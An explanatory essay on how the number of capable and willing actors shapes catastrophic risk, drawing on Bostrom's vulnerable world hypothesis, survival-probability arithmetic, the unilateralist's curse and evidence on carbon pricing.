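# Threats That Need Few Actors and Threats That Need Many: How the Number of Capable Actors Decides Which Policies Can Prevent Catastrophe

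## What does it mean for a catastrophe to need few actors or many?

Man-made catastrophes differ in how many people have to act before they happen. Global warming takes an enormous number. CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), the Australian science agency's summary of a yearly international stocktake, projects that human activity will emit about 43.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2026. Fossil fuels account for 38.2 billion tonnes, and land-use changes such as deforestation account for the rest. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives the same 38.2 billion tonnes for fossil fuels and cement together. These emissions come from car journeys, boilers, power stations and cleared fields, and removing any single journey, boiler, power station or field would not noticeably change the climate.

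A contagious pathogen, by contrast, might need only one team. If that team made a sufficiently lethal pathogen and released it, on purpose or by mistake, it would spread by infection, and the death toll would not depend on anyone else taking part. This case is hypothetical, while warming is under way, but it shows that two threats to very large numbers of people can need very different numbers of actors.

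The difference matters for policy. A government that wants less warming can tax carbon even if some people pay the tax and keep emitting, because warming depends on total emissions. A tax, or even a severe punishment, protects much less well against the pathogen if a single team is willing to accept the penalty, so somebody would have to notice that team and stop it.

### Four quantities behind "few" and "many"

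"Few" and "many" can refer to several counts that vary independently. *Actors needed* is the number who must act for the catastrophe to happen. Warming takes a large part of humanity, while the pathogen takes one actor, if a team counts as one. *Capable actors* are the people, groups or states that have the means to cause the harm or could readily get them. Nuclear war could begin with a decision in one state, and only nine states could make that decision. If a million people could each start a nuclear war, the number of actors needed would still be one, but the world would be far more dangerous.

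Ability is also different from inclination. The *willing share* is the fraction of capable actors who would use the means in a given period, whether they intend the harm or cause it by accident. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017), which models how long technological societies survive, makes the same distinction. Its variable E counts the entities able to end a civilisation, and P reflects their psychology and social circumstances. An entity counts towards E only if it can both make or obtain the weapon and deliver it on the scale required. E also depends on the balance between attack and defence, so a good enough defence could reduce the number of capable actors without making anyone less skilled. An average for P can mislead, because if even one capable entity is certain to act, the civilisation is certain to end, however peaceful the others are.

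What a government finally wants to know is how many actors somebody has to stop. Multiplying capable actors by the willing share gives the number who would act if nobody interfered. Prevention then means bringing that number below the number needed:

number to stop = (capable actors × willing share) − (actors needed − 1)

In a hypothetical case with a million capable actors, of whom one in ten thousand is willing, a hundred would act. Stopping forty-one of them is enough to prevent a catastrophe that needs sixty actors, but if it needs only one, all hundred have to fail. This calculation treats every act as equally harmful and the willing share as a fixed fraction, when it is really a probability that adds up over the years. It also ignores the difficulty of identifying the hundred, which may require police to search among the whole million.

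### The easy-nukes thought experiment

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom approached these questions through an alternative history of the atomic bomb. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, research showed that nobody can build a bomb without a few kilograms of either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and that making these materials is hard and costs a great deal. Bostrom imagines a world in which anybody could cause a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

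The imaginary Szilard sees at once that he must keep his discovery secret, but he has no way to do so. If he asks other physicists not to publish and gives no reason, few will listen; if he gives the reason, he has spread the idea. Others will discover it anyway, and eventually any inventive science student will be able to. Suppose the United States government then bans nuclear physics outside its own guarded laboratories. Expelled researchers will wonder why, and some will work it out, while scientists abroad are not bound by the ban. Confiscating the ingredients fails too, because metal, glass and batteries are everywhere. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, nihilists, extortionists and the merely curious destroy many cities, and the survivors live without glass or electricity under constant police raids. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until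 society is too broken for anyone to assemble another bomb.

No single bomber in this scenario destroys civilisation. One person would find it very hard to build hundreds of bombs and get them into hundreds of cities undetected, even if each bomb were simple to make, so the catastrophe needs hundreds of actors. Bostrom explains in a note that this large number is not reassuring, because the actors need not coordinate. Conspirators have to recruit, exchange messages and keep their members quiet, and each of these gives the police a chance to catch them that they would not have with bombers acting separately on their own grievances. The catastrophe requires only that enough people have the means, and that any person picked at random has some small chance of wanting to use them.

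Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the *apocalyptic residual*, the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. In a population of about eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If losing 300 cities would ruin civilisation and each of the 8,000 tried to destroy a different city, the authorities would have to stop about 7,700 of them to prevent that outcome. This number depends heavily on the one-in-a-million figure, which is Bostrom's judgement and is not based on crime statistics or surveys.

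In a *single-actor threat*, each destructive act takes only one person or a small group, even if the full catastrophe takes many such acts. How easy the acts must be for a catastrophe to result depends on how much each one destroys. Bostrom illustrates this with two further hypothetical inventions. In "moderately easy nukes", five semi-skilled people must work for a year to produce one bulky device with a yield of a few kilotons, well below that of the Hiroshima bomb. Well-resourced terrorist groups would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive, and he doubts that this would threaten civilisation as such. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five such people working for a year produce a biological agent that can kill billions from a single release. The difficulty and the number of capable teams are the same, yet Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within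 a few years. He points to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect, and to al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons and would likely have used them.

Of the four quantities, the number of actors needed distinguishes the two scenarios. A great many teams must succeed with the small bombs before civilisation is in danger, whereas one team is enough with the pathogen. A technology that is quite hard to use can therefore be worse than one that is easy to use.

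### The vulnerable world hypothesis and its types of threat

Bostrom generalises from these stories by comparing invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

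That condition has three features. First, states have limited capacity for preventive policing, so they cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal, even something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, global governance is limited, with no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake. Third, actors have diverse motives, with many pursuing money, power or comfort and a few belonging to the apocalyptic residual. Limited policing and diverse motives together make single-actor threats dangerous, because someone wants to do the harm and states cannot be sure of stopping them in time.

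Bostrom defines the devastation of civilisation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than half that lasts for over a decade. Fifteen per cent is about 1.2 billion people today, and more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. In the Great Depression, world output fell by 15 per cent or less and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom sets the bar below human extinction because he thinks disasters well short of it could be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, such as much closer surveillance or a form of world government.

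He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but adds that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that it is false. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, a reply to an early version of the argument, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making the world steadily more vulnerable to scenarios like easy nukes, and warned of the dangers of relying too heavily on governance. Humanity has drawn no black ball so far, but that is weak evidence about inventions that nobody has made yet.

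Bostrom sorts possible vulnerabilities by how they would bring down civilisation, and he calls the single-actor threat Type-1. The danger comes from the number of capable actors. Only a person with very unusual values would blow up a city, but when enough people are able to, some of them will have such values.

A *powerful-actor threat* (his Type-2a) comes from a few states or organisations that can devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so. His example, "safe first strike", is again an altered Cold War. Many strategists believe that by the mid-1960s each superpower could absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, largely because the other side could not find its missile submarines. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches very hard to detect, whoever struck first might have survived more or less unharmed, or at least believed they would, and each side would have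 had reason to fear that the other was about to strike. There are still two capable actors, as in the real Cold War, and bombs are no easier to build, but the willing share rises because ordinary leaders with ordinary motives now have a reason to attack.

In a *cumulative threat* (Type-2b), a great many actors each do slight harm, and none could do serious harm alone. The share of actors willing to do the harmful act is again high, because the act is profitable or convenient. Bostrom observes that warming would be no problem if only a small fraction of those able to drive cars or fell trees chose to do so. His example of this type is "worse global warming", a counterfactual in which the climate is several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide and temperatures rise by 15 or 20 degrees Celsius instead of about three. He does not rate actual warming as a threat on the scale of his definition,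 but it still illustrates how cumulative harm works, whatever its likely severity.

Type-0 covers accidental devastation, which requires no malicious actor. A technology carries a hidden danger, and responsible people go ahead with it after ordinary scrutiny and are unlucky.

### Counting drivers, companies or states

These counts mean little until we define an actor. Carbon emissions are the clearest example. If each driver and household is an actor, there are billions of emitters. Climate TRACE (2026), an independent project that tracks greenhouse gases at their source, lists 2,765,771 emissions sources, which summarise data on almost 745 million separate assets. Far fewer companies produce fossil fuels and cement. The South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported in *단 32개 기업이 전 세계 이산화탄소 절반 배출했다* (2026) ("Just 32 companies emitted half the world's carbon dioxide") that the think tank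 InfluenceMap traced half of the carbon dioxide emitted in 2024 to 32 producers, down from 36 the year before. The list of governments is shorter still. China, the United States, India and the European Union together produce 59 per cent of fossil emissions, according to the shares CSIRO reports.

Warming is a threat from many actors, not only from the 32 companies. Refineries run because drivers buy petrol, and even the ten largest producers together account for only 27.6 per cent of the 2024 total. No single company brings about dangerous warming by its own decision. The shorter lists are useful for deciding where to collect a tax or whom to bring to a negotiation.

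With nuclear weapons, the more likely error is to count too few actors. Nine states held an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the yearbook announcement from SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. They had deployed 4,012 of these with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert. Nine is the right number of actors for negotiating a treaty, but it may be too low for assessing the risk of an unauthorised launch. Bostrom cites the former war planner Daniel Ellsberg, who claims that for much of the Cold War the authority to launch American weapons extended several levels down the chain of command. The number of officers physically able to launch, with or without authority, was necessarily larger. During the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, the number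 of nuclear-armed states did not change, but at one point the plotters held all three of the Soviet Union's nuclear briefcases.

A sensible rule is to count as one actor each person or group that can carry out the act without anyone else's consent. For a nuclear launch, that may be a head of government or, where controls are loose, an officer. For driving to work, it is the driver. Five people who can make a pathogen only by working together are one capable actor, although the same specialists might form many different teams.

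The table applies this rule to four cases. The entries are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, and those for an engineered pandemic are the least certain, because nobody has reliably counted the people who could cause one. For nuclear arsenals, the entry "one" assumes a state with a large enough stockpile to devastate civilisation, which may not be true of all nine nuclear-armed states.

| Threat | Actors needed | Capable actors | Willing share | Number to stop |
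|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | A large part of humanity | Billions of people | Most of them, since emitting is useful | No particular person; enough people must emit less |
| Present nuclear arsenals | One state | Nine states, and an unknown number of leaders and officers within them | Low in peacetime, higher in a crisis | Every state or officer about to launch |
| Easy nukes (imaginary) | Hundreds, acting separately | Billions of people | More than one in a million, in Bostrom's judgement | Nearly all of several thousand people |
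| Engineered pandemic | One person or team | Unknown | Unknown, presumably very small | Every willing person or team |

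## How does risk grow with the number of people able to cause it?

To estimate how long a civilisation is likely to last, we have to convert the expected number of attempts into a cumulative probability of catastrophe.

Sotos does this with a short formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. Let E be the number of capable actors and P the probability that any one of them ends civilisation in a given year. One actor gets through a year without doing so with probability 1 − P. If the actors behave independently, all of them get through it with probability (1 − P)^E, and for y years in a row the probability is

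survival after y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The exponent is a number of actor-years. A hundred actors over ten years are as dangerous as ten actors over a hundred years. To find the median survival time, set the survival probability to one half and solve for y. When P is small, the answer is very nearly

median survival = 0.7 / (E × P)

where 0.7 is the natural logarithm of 2, rounded up slightly. Ten times as many capable actors therefore cut the median survival time to a tenth, unless each actor also becomes ten times less likely to act.

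For a civilisation to have a median survival of at least 1,000 years with two capable actors, such as a pair of hostile superpowers, each must have less than about one chance in 2,900 per year of ending it. With a million actors, each must have less than one chance in 1.4 billion. If each actor's chance is one in ten million per year, median survival is about 690 years with 10,000 actors and about seven years with a million. Sotos estimates the number of capable actors in biotechnology from the research literature and calculates that humanity would survive for decades to centuries, even with optimistic assumptions about how likely each actor is to cause a catastrophe.

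The share of civilisations still surviving halves with each median lifespan of a few centuries, so Sotos calculates that only one in 10^24 would remain after 80 medians. He offers this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations if Earth is nothing special. Cooper had simulated a similar process a few years earlier. His *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (2013) argues that any species able to build rockets will almost immediately use the same computers to decode its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. The lack of any sign of alien civilisations is weak support for either model, since it has many other possible explanations, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

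### Accidents and good intentions

Accidents alone can end a civilisation. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines a planet of ten billion people, 500 of whom can press a "doomsday button". None of them wants to press it, but each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so by accident in any decade. The chance that all 500 avoid an accident for a decade is 0.99^500, or about 0.7 per cent, so civilisation would almost certainly end within ten years. The median survival time is about 17 months. For civilisation to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, each person's chance of an accident would have to be roughly one in 47,000 per decade, nearly 500 times lower than in the example.

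This limits how much good character can reduce the risk. Torres also compares a world of peaceful people, nearly all of whom have access to world-destroying weapons, with a world of psychopaths in which only a quarter of the population has access to a single weapon. The peaceful world is safer from deliberate attacks, but Torres finds no apparent connection between moral character and avoiding errors, so a peaceful population might set off a weapon by accident as often as a cruel one.

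Well-meaning people can also do harm on purpose, in the belief that they are doing good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take some action that affects everybody. All of them care only about the common good, and each will act if they think the action does more good than harm. Each person's estimate equals the action's true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, most people will probably see that it is, but anyone whose error is large enough in the optimistic direction will go ahead. Let p be the probability that one person makes such a mistake. The probability that at least one of N people does is

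1 − (1 − p)^N

which has the same form as Sotos's formula. The authors call this effect the *unilateralist's curse*. Suppose that the errors follow a normal distribution and that the true value of the action is one standard deviation below zero. Then p is about 16 per cent. With four people the chance that somebody acts is about 50 per cent, and with twenty it is 97 per cent, although nobody has become any less careful.

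In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing aerosols. Nineteen decide against it and one goes ahead. In a real example from 1859, Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

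Very few people would mistake a catastrophic action for a good idea, but in a large enough group someone might. In the model, if an action is so harmful that its value lies five standard deviations below zero, only about one person in 3.5 million would make that mistake. Four decision-makers would be quite safe, but a million would have about a 25 per cent chance of including someone who makes it. This figure depends heavily on the assumption that errors follow a normal distribution, which makes extreme errors very rare. If people are wildly wrong more often than that, the danger is greater.

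Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They could share their evidence, hold a vote or defer to an existing institution. Even without communicating, each could require a higher estimate before acting. In one version of the model, two people do best if each acts only when their estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and with four people the threshold is one standard deviation. Because the threshold rises with the number of people, each person needs some idea of how many others face the same choice.

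Bostrom and colleagues raise a serious doubt about their own advice to conform. Many things we now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries would have outvoted them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most colleagues with the same clearance presumably disagreed with him. The forum essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this doubt. Bostrom and colleagues answer it by suggesting that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse happened to push them in the right direction. Neither answer shows that conformity is a good rule in general. The case for it is stronger when the possible harm is irreversible and very large, because the gains from a few good mavericks then can't make up for the damage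 done by one bad one.

### The interception rate a policy must reach

If some capable actors will try to cause a catastrophe, whatever their reasons, the authorities have to stop them. To see how reliably they must do so, suppose that one capable person in a million tries each year, that a single success is a catastrophe, and that a government wants a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one for a century.

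For rare, independent events, the probability that none happens is e^(−m), where m is the expected number. This is the Poisson distribution, and it gives almost exactly the same answers as Sotos's formula. A 90 per cent chance of no success therefore allows an expected number of successes of about 0.105. Dividing this by the expected number of attempts gives the share of attempts that may get through, so

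required interception rate = 1 − 0.105 / (expected attempts in the century)

If the expected number of attempts is already below 0.105, the government need not intercept anyone.

| Capable actors | Expected attempts in a century | Required interception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | None |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | None |
| 10,000 | 1 | About 89 per cent |
| 1 million | 100 | About 99.9 per cent |
| 1 billion | 100,000 | About 99.9999 per cent |

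The share of attempts the government must stop rises abruptly. With 1,000 capable actors, it could do nothing and still meet its target, but with 10,000 it has to stop almost nine attempts in ten. The target allows about one failure every 950 years regardless of the number of actors, so each further tenfold increase in capable actors cuts the share of attempts the government can miss to a tenth. With a million capable actors it can miss one attempt in about 950, and with a billion, one in about 950,000.

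A 90 per cent chance of surviving a century is also a rather low standard. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a preprint on the safety of space settlements, uses 99 per cent per century as a design example. With a million capable actors, that standard lowers the permissible failure rate by another factor of ten, to about one attempt in 10,000.

Two layers of protection that each stop 99.9 per cent of attempts would together stop 99.9999 per cent, but only if they fail for unrelated reasons. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* notes that identical backup units exposed to the same software defect do not fail independently. Two police forces that rely on the same list of suspects would have a similar weakness, since a person missing from the list would get past both. These rates also don't count the innocent people whom such a system would wrongly flag.

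When a threat is cumulative, such as pollution from a million people who each cause a little, a policy that changes 90 per cent of their conduct removes roughly 90 per cent of the harm, and it hardly matters who carries on polluting. But if each of those people could cause a catastrophe alone, a policy that stops 90 per cent of attempts would cut the expected number of catastrophes in the century from 100 to ten, and the chance of having none would be about one in 22,000.

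The policy in that second case still has some value because it delays the first success. With no interception, the median wait would be about eight months, and with 90 per cent interception it would be about seven years. The case differs from pollution because the first success does all the damage, not because the attackers are deliberate. If each success destroyed one building, stopping 90 per cent of attempts would prevent 90 per cent of the damage, just as with pollution.

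### Why halving the number of willing people might change little

A government could try to reduce the number of people who want to destroy civilisation, rather than catch them. Bostrom is pessimistic about this, estimating that halving this "apocalyptic residual" would directly reduce the expected risk from single-actor threats by only about 5 or 10 per cent.

We don't know how destructive future technologies will be. If someone invents one that lets an average person easily kill at least a million people, Bostrom thinks it roughly as likely that this person could kill one million as ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The more each person can destroy, the fewer willing people it takes to devastate civilisation. So we should also be very unsure how many it takes, and Bostrom suggests treating several powers of ten as about equally likely.

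Suppose the number of people required to cause a catastrophe lies somewhere between one and 10,000, a range of four powers of ten. If the probability is spread evenly across those powers of ten (a log-uniform distribution), the ranges 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 and 1,000 to 10,000 each have a 25 per cent probability. If 10,000 people are willing and able to act, there are enough of them in every case. Halving their number to 5,000 prevents catastrophe only if the number required is between 5,000 and 10,000. A factor of two is 0.3 of a power of ten, so the probability of this is 0.3 divided by 4, or 7.5 per cent. A range of three powers of ten would give 10 per cent and a range of six would give 5 per cent, which matches Bostrom's figures.

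The reconstruction also shows that these figures depend on a large residual. If only 100 people were willing and able to act, they would be enough to cause a catastrophe in half of the cases. Halving their number would again cut the risk by 7.5 percentage points, but from 50 per cent rather than 100 per cent, which is a relative fall of 15 per cent.

More importantly, 7.5 per cent is an average over technologies that nobody has invented. For a particular technology that needs many successes, halving the number of willing people tends either to barely change the risk or to remove almost all of it. Suppose a technology devastates civilisation if at least a hundred people succeed within some period. If the expected number of successes is 1,000, halving it to 500 makes no practical difference. If the expected number is 100, the Poisson distribution gives a 51 per cent chance of at least a hundred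 successes, and halving the expected number to 50 reduces that chance to about three in ten billion.

Halving each actor's likelihood of acting also works well when the expected number of attempts is far below one. In the table's first row, 100 capable actors produce about a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in a century, and halving reduces this to about 0.5 per cent. Bostrom similarly thinks that if a dangerous biological technique were at first usable only by specialists in a certain type of laboratory, screening applicants for those jobs could reduce the risk appreciably for a few years. His pessimism applies to the later stage, when the technique has become easy enough for ordinary people.

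### Actors who differ, imitate one another or fail

The analysis so far assumes that all actors are equally dangerous, act independently and succeed at every attempt that is not intercepted. None of these assumptions is realistic, but relaxing them does not always raise the estimated risk.

Sotos says that survival becomes less likely if P varies around the same average, which is true when the variation is among independent actors. Two actors who each have a 10 per cent chance of ending civilisation in a year leave it an 81 per cent chance of surviving. If one has a 20 per cent chance and the other has none, survival falls to 80 per cent. The effect is large only when someone is very dangerous. Ten thousand actors who each have a one in 10,000 chance leave a 37 per cent chance of survival, but if one of them has a 100 per cent chance and the rest have none, survival is impossible. When every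 P is tiny, survival depends almost entirely on their sum, so it matters little how the danger is distributed.

Uncertainty about P has the opposite effect. Suppose that a million actors share the same P. If we knew that P was one in ten million, we should expect ten catastrophes in a century and give civilisation about one chance in 22,000 of surviving. But if we think there is a 90 per cent chance that P is only one in a billion and a 10 per cent chance that it is one in a million, the probability of survival is about 81 per cent, even though the average P is still about one in ten million. Civilisation would probably survive the lower P and almost certainly not the higher one, so raising the higher value further would increase the average but barely change the chance of survival. Putting a single best guess for P into the formula therefore makes survival look far less likely than it is.

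That 81 per cent is not very reassuring, because it includes a one in ten chance of near-certain ruin within a few years. We also cannot quickly learn from a good record which world we live in. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* applies a standard statistical rule to space habitats: if nothing has gone wrong in n years of exposure, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/n. To show that P is below one in ten million, we would need 30 million actor-years without a catastrophe. That would take 30 years with a million capable actors and 300,000 years with a hundred.

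By then the number of actors would probably have changed. In *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, an unfinished draft, Shovelain and Turchin (2018) object to Sotos's assumption that the number of actors, E, stays constant, because falling prices make technology available to more people. They let the number grow exponentially and find that the risk goes from negligible to overwhelming within a few doublings. Their main example overstates how quickly this happens because it applies the final number of actors to every earlier year. Using each year's own number gives a 36 per cent chance of catastrophe after 20 years instead of their 99 per cent. But the corrected risk reaches 99 per cent less than five years later, so the mistake only slightly weakens their argument.

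In the earlier example, a constant 100 actors, each with a one in a million chance per year of causing a catastrophe, give a median survival of about 6,900 years. If the number of actors doubled every five years, the median would fall to about 50 years. Making every actor ten times less dangerous would then add only about 17 years, because the growing number of actors would soon cancel the improvement. Such growth can't continue forever, if only because the number of people is limited, and a good defence could bring E down again. Still, a low risk today is weak evidence that the risk will be low a few decades later.

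Actors may also influence one another. Bostrom suggests that after a first attack, everyone would know that such a thing was possible, and more people would think of doing it. Imitation increases the risk if it adds attempts. If it only makes the same expected number of attempts arrive in clusters, it reduces the risk when one success is enough for catastrophe, because a century with no attempts becomes more likely. For example, if ten independent attempts are expected in a century, the chance of none is one in 22,000. If attempts always come in groups of ten, with one group expected per century, the chance of none is 37 per cent.

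When a catastrophe needs many successes, clustering makes it more likely. If ten independent successes are expected per century, there is practically no chance of reaching a hundred. If successes instead come in waves of a hundred, with one wave expected every thousand years, the expected number per century is still ten, but the chance of reaching a hundred is almost 10 per cent. For a threat like easy nukes, a wave of imitation could therefore be more dangerous than a steady series of unconnected attacks.

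Finally, most attempts at anything difficult fail. If half of all attempts failed on their own, risk would fall by as much as if half were intercepted, which is very little with a million capable actors. Failure matters much more when a task has many steps and people differ in their ability to complete them. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, use a model of this kind to ask whether biological risk comes mainly from the many actors with few resources or the few with a lot of power.

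Suppose that 1,000 weak actors each have a 50 per cent chance of completing any one step, that ten strong actors each have a 95 per cent chance, and that all of them try. If the task has ten steps, a weak actor succeeds about once in a thousand attempts and a strong one about 60 per cent of the time. We should then expect about one success from the weak actors and six from the strong ones, even though the weak actors outnumber the strong by 100 to one. If the task has only three steps, we should expect 125 successes from the weak actors and fewer than nine from the strong ones.

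The fuller model in *Who Should We Fear More* has the same pattern. When an attack takes many steps, the likeliest perpetrator is a powerful actor, but as the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the likelier source. A technology that removes a few steps from a difficult task could therefore both raise the total risk and move most of the danger from a handful of governments and large organisations, which are fairly easy to identify, to a large number of people who are harder to identify.

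## Why can a tax work when the harm comes from many people?

When many people each do a little harm, economists usually recommend a tax on the harmful act. Burning coal, for example, creates an *externality*, a cost that falls on other people. Because people who burn coal don't pay this cost, they burn too much. A *Pigouvian tax* adds the cost to the price. *The Design of a Carbon Tax* (Metcalf and Weisbach, 2009) gives the standard rule that the tax rate should equal the marginal harm, the harm done by one more tonne of emissions.

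Suppose that a power station, a cement works and an airline each emit 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and that every tonne does $60 of damage. The power station can avoid its first tonne for $1, its second for $2 and so on. At the cement works the cost rises in steps of $3, and at the airline in steps of $6. If the government taxes emissions at $60 a tonne, each firm will cut its emissions until avoiding another tonne would cost more than the tax. The table compares this with an order that tells every firm to cut 30 tonnes.

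| Firm | Tonnes cut under the tax | Cost of these cuts | Cost if every firm must cut 30 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | 60 | $1,830 | $465 |
| Cement works | 20 | $630 | $1,395 |
| Airline | 10 | $330 | $2,790 |
| Total | 90 | $2,790 | $4,650 |

Both policies remove 90 tonnes, but the order costs two-thirds more because it makes the airline avoid tonnes that the power station could have avoided cheaply. Under the tax, the firms also pay $12,600 on the 210 tonnes they still emit. The government can spend that money or return it to the public, so it is not a loss to society as a whole.

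Officials could achieve the same result by giving orders only if they knew what each firm's cuts would cost, and firms have good reason to exaggerate those costs. With a tax, officials only need to estimate the damage per tonne and measure emissions. If the airline paid the tax without cutting its emissions, emissions would still fall by 80 tonnes instead of 90. Many governments instead use an *emissions trading system*, in which they issue a limited number of permits to emit and let firms buy and sell them. The price of a permit has much the same effect as a tax.

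### Why late payment and some evasion are tolerable

A tax is a *broad behavioural measure*, a rule or price that changes how a whole population behaves without singling out individuals. Bostrom argues that such measures could be enough even for "worse global warming", his imaginary world with a far more sensitive climate, because dangerous levels of emissions take time to build up. Nobody has to prevent a particular act of pollution. The authorities can hold polluters accountable afterwards, and it does not matter much if a few escape.

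A tax can be enforced late when the harm comes from many people, because each one adds little to it. Tax offices learn this year what a company emitted last year, and an auditor may find a false declaration several years later and charge the company the unpaid tax with interest. A company that hid a million tonnes would have added only about 0.002 per cent to a year's global carbon dioxide emissions.

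A tax on emissions can also work when some emitters never pay it. A government can raise the rate a little for everyone else, and their extra cuts can make up the difference because a tonne has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it.

### Would appeals to conscience be enough?

Bostrom also considers whether people might hold back voluntarily. He imagines an action, available to almost everybody, that saves each person who takes it X per cent of their annual income. If half of the world's population takes it, civilisation collapses. At X = 0 hardly anyone would take it, but more people would as X increased. Bostrom thinks that half of the population would probably take it at quite a small X, perhaps below 1 per cent.

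His evidence is how little most people give to global charities. He admits that this may be misleading, since people might sacrifice more to avoid contributing to a disaster than they would to do good. But even if a very successful campaign doubled everyone's altruism, so that half the population gave in to a gain of 2 per cent of income instead of 1 per cent, it would save civilisation only if the action was worth between 1 and 2 per cent. If the action could be worth anything from 0.1 to 100 per cent of income, with each tenfold range equally likely, the campaign would make the difference in only about one case in ten.

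A tax can be adjusted to how much people gain from the harmful action. If the action saves 5 per cent of income and half the population would resist a gain of 1 per cent, a tax of slightly more than 4 per cent should be enough, because it reduces the net gain to less than 1 per cent. If the authorities catch only four-fifths of the people who take the action, the tax must be slightly more than 5 per cent to have the same average effect. These rates are modest for a policy that prevents the collapse of civilisation, because the tax needed depends on what each person gains, however large the combined harm.

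Altruism could still matter indirectly. Bostrom suggests that if many people became slightly more benevolent, society might become more cooperative and support stronger government measures. Someone who would not give up 3 per cent of their income if no one else did might well vote for a tax that led most people to refrain from the harmful activity, since the sacrifice would then achieve something.

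### What carbon prices have achieved

The World Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing 2026* (2026) lists 87 carbon taxes and trading systems, which cover nearly 30 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions. The average price has doubled in a decade to nearly $21 a tonne, according to the report's press release, *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026).

Carbon prices vary widely around that average. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*, show that less than 0.5 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions are priced above $100 a tonne. Around 5 per cent, mostly in the European Union's trading system, are priced between $65 and $90. Most schemes charge less than $10, and 71 per cent of emissions have no carbon price.

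To find out whether a carbon price has reduced emissions, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without it. They usually compare firms or regions that face the price with similar ones that do not, before and after its introduction. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of ex-post evaluations*, searched 16,748 articles and found 80 such studies, which contain 483 estimates for 21 schemes. On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions to 10.4 per cent below what they would otherwise have been (95 per cent confidence interval 8.9 to 11.9 per cent).

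Journals may be more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which would make this average too high. Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation using only estimates with adequate statistical power, meaning a good chance of detecting a real effect. Only about 30 per cent of the estimates qualified, and the average reduction fell to 6.8 per cent. In addition, 46 per cent of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias. Excluding them hardly changed the overall average, but it moved the results for some individual schemes by up to five percentage points.

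The highest prices don't go with the largest reductions. The table gives the estimates for four schemes before the correction for publication bias, with prices in 2010 dollars.

| Scheme | Average price per tonne | Estimated reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations in north-eastern US states | $3 | About 21 per cent |
| Eight Chinese pilot trading systems | Below $8 in each | 13.1 per cent |
| European Union trading system | $20 | 7.3 per cent |
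| British Columbia carbon tax | $18 | 5.4 per cent |

The American scheme started at about the same time as the shale gas boom, which made it much cheaper to replace coal with gas, so the carbon price may not have caused all of the reduction in emissions. In China, cuts were probably cheaper to make, and firms may have taken even a low price as a sign that the government was serious. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about what would happen if one country raised its own price. Studies of fuel prices are more useful for that question. Earlier meta-analyses cited by Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found that a 1 per cent rise in the price of fuel reduces consumption by 0.31 to 0.85 per cent in the long run. Using data from 121 countries, Kohlscheen, Moessner and Takats (2025) also find in *Effects of carbon pricing and other climate policies on CO2 emissions* that higher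 carbon taxes and permit prices reduce emissions.

The 2024 meta-analysis has drawn criticism. Its abstract reports substantial reductions for at least 17 of the 21 schemes, and a press release announced that "Carbon pricing works". *The Power of Carbon Pricing* (Brodeur, Rose and colleagues, 2026) re-examines whether the evidence supports these claims, using the meta-analysis's own criteria for statistical power and bias. The claim about individual schemes looks more fragile than the estimate of the average reduction, because many of the schemes have been the subject of only one or two studies.

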